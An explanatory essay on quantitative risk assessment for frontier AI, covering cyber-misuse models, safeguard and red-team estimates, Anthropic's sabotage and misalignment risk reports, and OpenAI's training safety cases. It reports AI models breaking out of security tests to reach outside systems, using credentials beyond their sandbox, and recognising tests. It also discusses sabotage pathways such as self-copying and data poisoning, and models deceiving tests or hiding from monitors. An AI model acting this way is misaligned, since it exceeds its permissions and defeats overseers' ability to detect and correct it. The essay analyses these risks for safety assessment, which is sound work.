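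OpenAI names two pathways to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. For each, it lists safeguards and gives some test results but does not estimate the probability of severe harm. Its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is a qualitative judgement, like the template's "no unacceptable risk".

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. That figure is not the chance of a real attack succeeding, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse. But the argument depends heavily on the safeguards beyond the model's refusals, and on whether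 a prompt that defeats one safeguard also tends to defeat the others.

To test the model's own behaviour, OpenAI simulated an earlier incident in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra did so in none. Even if a model made no attempts in 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. These results also apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

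Theft is also a bigger concern when a safety case relies on safeguards. A stolen copy of a model that can't help attackers is no use to them, but thieves could run a stolen copy of Astra, with its capabilities intact, without OpenAI's classifiers, account checks or monitors. OpenAI said in August that it was strengthening the protection and encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A safety case for a model like Astra also has to show that these protections work.

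## Probability models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that advocates quantitative risk assessment for AI, has tried to estimate how much harm AI-enabled cyberattacks could do, which OpenAI did not do in its argument about Astra. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, the second paper estimates the expected yearly damage in US dollars, first without AI and then with AI of a given ability.

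### Four factors and a chain of steps

SaferAI's team defines a scenario by who attacks, what they attack and how. Combining existing classifications of all three would give 560 scenarios. The team favoured attacks that had been common and dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Ransomware and sabotage of electricity networks each appear twice, once with a smaller target and once with a larger one, to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

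Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad objectives, such as getting into a network. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model resembles a single path through an event tree. They considered mapping every route through a typical network instead, but data at that level are scarce and specialists would have had to supply far more numbers. The simpler model makes each question harder to answer. For example, an attacker may need to gain extra permissions several times, and the specialist has to combine them all into one probability. The model also leaves out partial success, such as breaking in but leaving traces that help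 the victim later.

Murray and colleagues draw on police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases for the baseline without AI, and a specialist reviews each model. To test this review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that one specialist could spot planted errors, not that the other nine figures were right.

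### Ransomware against smaller companies

One of the nine scenarios involves a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They rent ransomware from a larger criminal organisation, break into a company with 75 to 250 employees, and steal and encrypt its data. They then demand payment, hoping for about $100,000 on average.

To estimate how many such gangs exist, Murray and colleagues began with 700 "affiliates", the individuals and groups that rent ransomware. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% get in by exploiting a software flaw:

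200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which they round to 10.

The shares come from different sources, some of which conflict, and multiplying them assumes they are independent. If gangs that attack smaller companies are less likely to use encryption, the resulting estimate is too high.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. The team estimated that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, for an average of 4.25 days. It concluded that a gang could make about 150 attempts a year, allowing for the difficulty of managing several attacks at once. Working back from counts of successful attacks gave 350, and the team settled on 200. Published totals were little help. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the team assumed were involved,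 but that figure may well include every scan or email.

| Factor, without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The baseline chances of success are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining wider permissions, 65% for spreading through the network, 80% for locking the data and about 30% for getting paid. Together they give

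0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.033.

The team did not ask specialists about steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time, and including any of these steps would lower the result somewhat.

In a rough calculation with the most likely values, the gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, lock the data of about 220 companies and collect about 65 ransoms. At $100,000 each, the ransoms come to $6.5 million. The total is about $250,000 with both factors in the table at their low values and about $65 million with both at their high values. Both factors would have to be extreme at once to reach either end, so this range is wider than a 90% range for the number of attacks. But the calculation leaves out the victims' recovery costs and any uncertainty about the steps or the size of the ransom, all of which SaferAI's model includes.

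SaferAI's model treats every factor as a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team uses a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the table's figures were the absolute limits, the averages would be 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attempts in total. That is about 50% more than the most likely values give, because the high estimates are further from those values than the low ones are. The real limits are wider, since the table gives percentiles. Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The resulting spread describes uncertainty about average yearly damage. It does not show how bad an exceptional year could be, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

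### From a test score to a probability

To add AI to the model, the team needed to know how an AI system's abilities would change each factor. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges like those in the cyber inability template, and BountyBench is based on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked specialists questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with full access to that system to complete this step?"

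The team's question assumes that a system that solves one task can also solve every easier one, but real systems don't always fit this pattern. In the best BountyBench result the team knew of in October 2025, a system found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added these ranks, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The specialists were therefore judging a hypothetical system with quite different abilities from the real one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

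Some steps also have little to do with the tests. The specialists disagreed strongly about whether an AI system that is good at finding software flaws would also be better at persuading a company to pay, and many found this hard to judge from the benchmark.

### Nine specialists and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten factors that AI might change, and the team asked about each one at five levels of AI ability, so every specialist had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the specialist's confidence that the truth lay between them, and reasons. The group then discussed its answers in an online workshop, and everyone estimated again. This form of expert elicitation took so much time that the team used it for only one of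 the nine scenarios.

For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and instructed it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values. The team also ran this simulation on the ransomware scenario to compare the two sets of estimates.

For the probability of completing a step, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, they were up to 70% lower. Differences of that size multiply. If the simulated estimates were 70% lower for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage, the total would be

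0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

of the human one, or 37 times smaller. In the actual results, the human specialists' estimate of how much AI increases the damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The close agreement on individual steps is therefore little reassurance about the totals for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. Murray and colleagues think those totals may be systematically too low.

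The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The correlation between how much a specialist disagreed with the rest of the group and how wide a range they gave varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine specialists. The simulated specialists sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, even though, according to the instructions, it could do everything the weaker one could. In an earlier test, the simulation's answers closely matched those of only one of two human groups, so the two groups also differed from each other.

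### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The largest increase was for invoice fraud by an amateur, where the simulated specialists predicted that AI would help the attacker write personalised emails and research victims. The estimates rose further for AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

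Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the factors to see where the increases came from, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and makes success eight times as likely, damage rises sixteenfold. That is four doublings, one from the number of attackers (25% of the increase) and three from the chance of success (75%). No factor dominated across the nine scenarios.

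In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated specialists thought that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with limits of 1 and 40. By the formula above, the average is 13.5. A simulated specialist who thinks AI makes no difference might answer 10 again, but with limits of 6 and 14, which lowers the average to 10. If the same narrowing also applied to the number of attempts and the damage per attack, the estimated total would fall by about 60%, even though the specialist's best guesses had not changed.

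Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models also assume that defenders do not improve their methods in response to AI, and that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, as if it had no safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a system would want to account for both improved defences and safeguards.

### Adding safeguards to the calculation

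*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one way to include safeguards in a risk estimate. A hypothetical developer hires a red team, specialists who act as attackers, to try to get past the safeguards. The developer then enters the results into a numerical model of how much risk the AI system adds.

For example, suppose an AI system without safeguards would raise the number of successful attacks of some kind from 10 a year to 30. The red team needs about 50 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that only one in ten attackers would put in that much effort. With the safeguards, the system then adds 2 attacks a year instead of 20. If someone publishes a way past the safeguards and half of all attackers can use it, the system adds 10 attacks a year, although neither the system nor its safeguards have changed.

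A calculation like this makes red-team results much more useful to someone deciding on a release, because "50 hours" means little until it is connected to what attackers would do. But the red team measures only the 50 hours, and the share of attackers who would persist that long is a matter of judgement. That share affects the answer just as much.

### Thresholds and probability bands

Jackson and colleagues have proposed a model for judging whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as pausing a release or ordering an audit. This is a narrower question than how much damage to expect each year. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each factor. SaferAI's calculation also uses a Bayesian network, but it follows one attack from start to finish,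 while Jackson and colleagues model the wider system and include defences and other controls as separate factors.

A Bayesian network can revise its estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a system has crossed the threshold. A red team then carries out a difficult attack with the system's help, which would happen 80% of the time if the system had crossed the threshold and 20% of the time if it had not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance rises to

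(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

However, the tables grow quickly. A factor that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs 8 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders each changing their methods in response to the other. And specialists would have to estimate the 80% and 20% in the example from very few cases.

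In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about what such models leave out. They object that assessors usually pick a few well-known dangers and do not record why. In their framework, assessors examine the AI system one aspect at a time, covering its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, and also work backwards from the harm to the system features that would make it possible, as in a fault tree.

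Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities are unrealistic for events with little or no history, so assessors choose bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Suppose an assessor puts these between 0.1 and 1, between 0.001 and 0.01, and between 0.01 and 0.1. The result is between one in a million and one in a thousand. This range reflects the assessor's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure would, but it includes values above and below a limit of, say, one in 100,000, so the assessor couldn't use it to decide whether a system with that limit is acceptable.

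This framework is more likely than SaferAI's to find an unfamiliar hazard, because assessors start from the system rather than from a record of past attacks. Murray and colleagues reply that the list of scenarios could become overwhelming. They accept that their own selection favours familiar attacks, but thought in 2025 that new kinds would make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. None of their nine scenarios involves an AI system attacking on its own. The real break-in by AI agents that OpenAI later simulated to test Astra shows how quickly a selection based on past attacks can become incomplete, though it doesn't show that such attacks cause much of the damage.

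### Dependence, outgrown tests and missing baselines

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop with 22 experts on unsolved problems in AI risk modelling. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors, so the workshop's criticisms come partly from people who build the models.

One problem is that the factors depend on one another. A model with ten factors has

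10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs that might be related. Most current models assume that none of them are, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose there is an even chance that AI multiplies both the number of attempts and the chance of success by ten, and an even chance that it changes neither. Damage then rises either 100-fold or not at all, for an average of 50.5 times the baseline. An analyst who treats the two factors as independent gets an average of 5.5 for each, and so about 30 times the baseline.

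SaferAI's simulation captures some of this dependence. Each draw takes every factor from the same specialist, so the estimates of someone who expects AI to help with everything stay together. The simulation does not capture the likelihood that more criminals would take up a kind of attack once it succeeds more often. Adding all 45 relationships would not obviously improve the simulation, because nobody has good data on them and the extra uncertainty could outweigh the gain.

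Benchmarks also become less useful once AI systems solve every task, because the score can no longer distinguish a capable system from a much more capable one. Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is not one of the two benchmarks SaferAI used. Switching to a new benchmark means asking the specialists again, and Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take each specialist up to a month of part-time work.

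A third difficulty is that the baseline without AI is disappearing. As criminals use AI for more of their work, nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it. SaferAI relied mostly on older statistics, but some of its sources cover early 2025, when criminals could already use language models. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually need experiments in which some people have AI and others don't. Such experiments would be feasible for some kinds of attack, but not for attacks by foreign intelligence agencies, which researchers can't recruit as participants.

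Workshop participants also pointed out that a model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator can act if the lower bound exceeds the risk limit, since the omitted attacks could only add to the risk, but a lower bound under the limit doesn't show that the system is acceptable.

### Checks against real attacks

Murray and colleagues have tested whether their methods agree with one another, but they do not report comparing their estimates with attacks that later took place. In one test, they gave the simulated specialists scores for the same AI systems on Cybench and on BountyBench, and the resulting estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described checking simulated estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved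 challenge.

The models make testable predictions. One model implies that gangs which both steal and encrypt data will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security companies would notice the increase. Its cause would be harder to identify, because AI improves from month to month while police close down some gangs and others change their methods. Murray and colleagues therefore hope to publish predictions before controlled experiments on how much AI helps attackers, where the cause would be clearer.

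Until someone does this, the evidence for these estimates is weaker than the evidence for the Reactor Safety Study, which could use failure data for pumps and valves. SaferAI's baseline has some data of this kind, but the estimates of what AI adds rely on the judgement of nine people for one scenario and of a language model for the other eight.

### Bottlenecks and safeguards

A model can help compare options even if its estimate of total risk is unreliable. In the ransomware scenario, attackers who reach the data-locking step already succeed at it 80% of the time, so AI could make success at that step at most 1.25 times as likely. The payment step succeeds 30% of the time, so AI could make success there more than three times as likely. The number of attempts has no fixed ceiling, so research on how AI affects it would probably reduce the uncertainty more than research on data locking.

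Analysts can use the same arithmetic to compare safeguards. Suppose one measure cuts an attacker's chance of getting in from 60% to 45%, and another cuts the chance of spreading through the network from 65% to 40%. The first reduces successful attacks by 25% and the second by 38%. The second measure is better whether there are 10 gangs or 100, because the number of gangs cancels out. The comparison fails if a measure also changes a factor the analyst held constant, for example by driving gangs to attack different companies.

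Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the options in the same order. The ammonia-plant teams agreed on rankings, which gives the suggestion some support, but the models would need different sources as well as different structures, or they could share the same errors.

Building a model also forces people to state what they disagree about. When SaferAI's nine specialists discussed how many new gangs AI would create, some argued that technical skill was not the main obstacle, because a newcomer first has to be accepted by an organisation that rents out ransomware. One such organisation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without such an organisation by using old, freely available ransomware code, though victims might not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. Investigators who study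 criminal groups could collect evidence on this question, which a benchmark score cannot settle. Anyone who disagrees with the specialists can change the number of gangs and run the model again.

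## Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models are structured much like SaferAI's cyberattack models, but they use words such as "unlikely" where SaferAI uses numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI began calling for a written safety argument before each large training run. Its guidelines mostly cover who reviews the argument and who can stop the run.

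### From one pilot to the whole company

Anthropic published the first of these reports in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

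Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version of its risk report because it could help people misuse the models or was commercially sensitive. It showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and any future models within a stated scope. A model outside that scope needs a new argument, so the scope has the same purpose as the allowance for improvement in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

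By February 2026 Anthropic was assessing its activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month gives each of four dangers one verbal rating.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that rapidly speeds up technical progress | Very low |
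| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

In each assessment, Anthropic considers both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers were equally dangerous, the second figure would be about ten times the first, but the summary has only one rating for each danger.

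Anthropic put a number on the severity of sabotage. It prioritized sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%, and reasoned that the expected harm from such sabotage is about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. It gave no comparable number for how likely the sabotage is, so readers can't calculate the overall risk.

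### Eight pathways and three factors

Anthropic lists eight pathways to sabotage. A model could do poor work across a lot of safety research or undermine a particular project. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt training data to help a future model with dangerous goals. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

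This part of the report lists possible failures, and Anthropic assesses the pathways one at a time. Its general argument in February made four claims: earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, tests found none, the model could not undermine those tests, and it had limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason without leaving a written trace. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes the same claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though the reviewers wanted further analysis in places.

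In August Anthropic rebuilt the argument around eight claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month is largely about misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic already knows of some misalignment in its models. There could also be unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, or that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is in effect a product:

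chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain (already observed) | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to some contexts | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

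The structure is that of a PRA, but the wording is imprecise. In the second row, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and "somewhat low" to mean 25%, for a product of one in 400. Another might take them to mean 5% and 45%, for a product of about one in 44. Both readers accept the row as written, but their estimates differ by a factor of nine before they consider the harm.

Anthropic's case that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on four arguments, two of which it thinks make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". They draw on its experience with earlier models, on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, on the details of how it trained the current models, and on its tests of them. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks that each argument alone would lower the probability to 20% ("unlikely") or 40% ("somewhat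 unlikely"). If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36,

which is a probability of about 3%. That supports "very unlikely".

However, the arguments share an assumption, stated as Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be able to deliberately deceive its tests and monitoring. If a model could do that, a clean record from earlier models and clean results from current tests would both be weak evidence. Without those two arguments, the odds are 4/9, a probability of about 31%. If false, this single assumption would therefore raise the estimate tenfold, the equivalent of a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges the danger by listing the possibility of stronger hidden abilities first among the limitations of its assessment.

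The same issue affects its argument about safeguards. Anthropic expects a misaligned model to attempt harm several times, so that monitors would catch at least one attempt and staff could act. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that ten independent attempts all go undetected is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the model has found a place that nobody monitors, all ten go undetected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz highlights Anthropic's disclosure that, in one case, unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

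Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways include those that matter. Anthropic has thought carefully about this but may still have missed some. The researcher who did a careful STPA of a car's brakes was confident that it was nearly complete, yet missed at least 8 of 30 hazards. Anthropic could test its claim by asking a second team to list pathways without seeing the first list. The overlap between the lists would give a rough idea of how many pathways both teams had missed.

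### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, though it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The risk had already been rising within the lower rating, since Anthropic had described the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic has not attached probabilities to the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the August change was. If the boundary between the ratings were one in 1,000, the risk could have moved from one in 1,100 to one in 900, or by much more.

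Two examples in the February report come closest to a rule for changing the rating. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible", depending also on the models' goals and how closely anyone monitored them.

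Evidence that models are finishing longer tasks, or that people are reviewing less of their work, should therefore raise the rating. Anthropic could measure both and say in advance how much change would justify a higher rating. For example, it might commit to raising the rating if more than a fifth of the code its models write goes into use without human review. This threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent the company from getting used to each small increase, as NASA did with damage to the Shuttle's O-rings.

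A rating should also change when a safeguard turns out not to work. In February Anthropic listed classifiers, filters that block requests for help with weapons, among its protections against biological attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it revised its earlier rating for existing kinds of weapon when it disclosed the gap. The new rating was still no worse than "low".

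The gap resembles the case of the Nimrod's fire-suppression system, which did not exist. A numerical model would have contained the same mistake unless someone had checked whether the filters were running. The gap doesn't show that any contractor wanted a weapon.

Anthropic also had an incomplete record of what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a security test. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report.

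All four tests had a faulty setup that told the model it was in a simulation and then connected it to the internet, so the incidents are weak evidence of dangerous goals. They are stronger evidence that the February assessment lacked relevant facts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about one time in 20.

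### Measured rates and an unchanged word

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is two cases per 1,000 scenarios, which is probably meaningless.

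The improvement over Mythos 5 is about twelvefold. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models in the August assessment, which also ended in a rating of "low", so the rating stayed the same despite a large change in a measured rate. There are reasonable grounds for keeping it. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of Anthropic's other recent models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. But a reader who sees only the two ratings would not know that the measured rate had improved.

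The rate also doesn't measure harm. Suppose a company gives the model a million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 offers a similar opening. The model would use outside credentials or files about 31 times a year, compared with 390 times for Mythos 5. To estimate harm from these counts, an analyst would need to know how often monitors miss such an act and how often it leads to serious damage. Anthropic's tests of its monitors give at least some evidence on the first. The second is much harder to estimate, because most such acts would probably do little harm and there is no record of a disastrous one.

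### An acceleration of just under two

Anthropic's assessment of automated research is the clearest example of how much a company can leave out by giving a verdict without stating its uncertainty. The company had set an early-warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI assisted the research. In its public report in August, it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

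Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company did exceed the factor of 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

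In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers still agreed with the overall rating that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. They also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger. But a company that reports only whether its models have crossed the threshold loses much of the early warning.

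METR published its own estimate in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the upper part of that range follows a lognormal curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

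These figures also describe progress on well-specified tasks, which may not match progress in research generally. But a critic can see how METR chose its comparison and how a different choice changes the result. For example, the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, recent progress would look faster than it was.

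### OpenAI's argument before a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". It expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

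Because the guidelines cover training, they partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers start writing safety cases just before release. During training, a model can do harm if it escapes from its sandbox, and engineers can still change how it is trained.

The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines require the argument to cover three layers of protection. The first is alignment training, in which staff and automated tools review the training data, fix tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The second is containment, which includes several barriers around the sandbox, attacks by OpenAI's own testers, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The third is live monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches a large share of real cases.

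The three layers are close to a failure list, since each addresses a way the run could go wrong. Recall is a probability, but it applies only to kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knows about. If a monitor catches 99% of cases of the known kinds and none of the others, and the others make up a tenth of all cases, its true recall is about 89%. OpenAI could measure the 99% by planting examples, but it would have to guess the tenth.

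### The dissent and the vetoes

Once the safety case is complete, a second author looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and presents the findings in a dissent. The training team has to respond. This process comes close to Leveson's proposal that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. It would also begin to provide the evidence that Clymer and Greenblatt's disagreement lacked, since OpenAI could compare the problems that the first and second authors find.

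The document mentions no numerical limit that either assessment has to meet. Numbers would make the dissent more useful. Suppose the training team estimates a one in 10,000 chance that a model reaches the internet during a run, and the dissenter estimates one in 100. A reviewer can then ask which assumption accounts for the hundredfold gap, much as the organisers of the ammonia study traced one of their largest disagreements to the length of a pipe. If the team writes "low" and the dissenter writes "moderate" instead, both may have the same probability in mind.

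The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If three leaders each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But all three read the same document, so if the flaw appears in neither the safety case nor the dissent, three vetoes offer little more protection than one.

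The Shuttle's review boards show another weakness of this arrangement. NASA tended to approve a waiver if nobody raised a point that needed more work, and people who hold a veto may likewise not use it. OpenAI wants leaders to be accountable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that both would form part of their performance reviews. That should encourage leaders to read the case carefully. It could also discourage them from calling something an incident if the reviews reward a clean record rather than prompt reporting.

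Two rules for stopping a run are more definite. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start its plan for pausing every affected run. NASA had nothing like the second rule while evidence against its booster joint accumulated. That rule still depends on someone judging a problem serious enough, and an employee can acknowledge an alert without resolving it. Both rules require people only to notice that the argument for safety no longer holds, not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

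### Two pauses

OpenAI published the guidelines while it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and lasted until 1 October. It was the second interruption in about a month. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI was already tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions at that time.

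The September pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop valuable work for 11 days. It also shows that the improvements begun in August were not enough to contain the later model, either because they were unfinished or because they did not cover a route to the internet.

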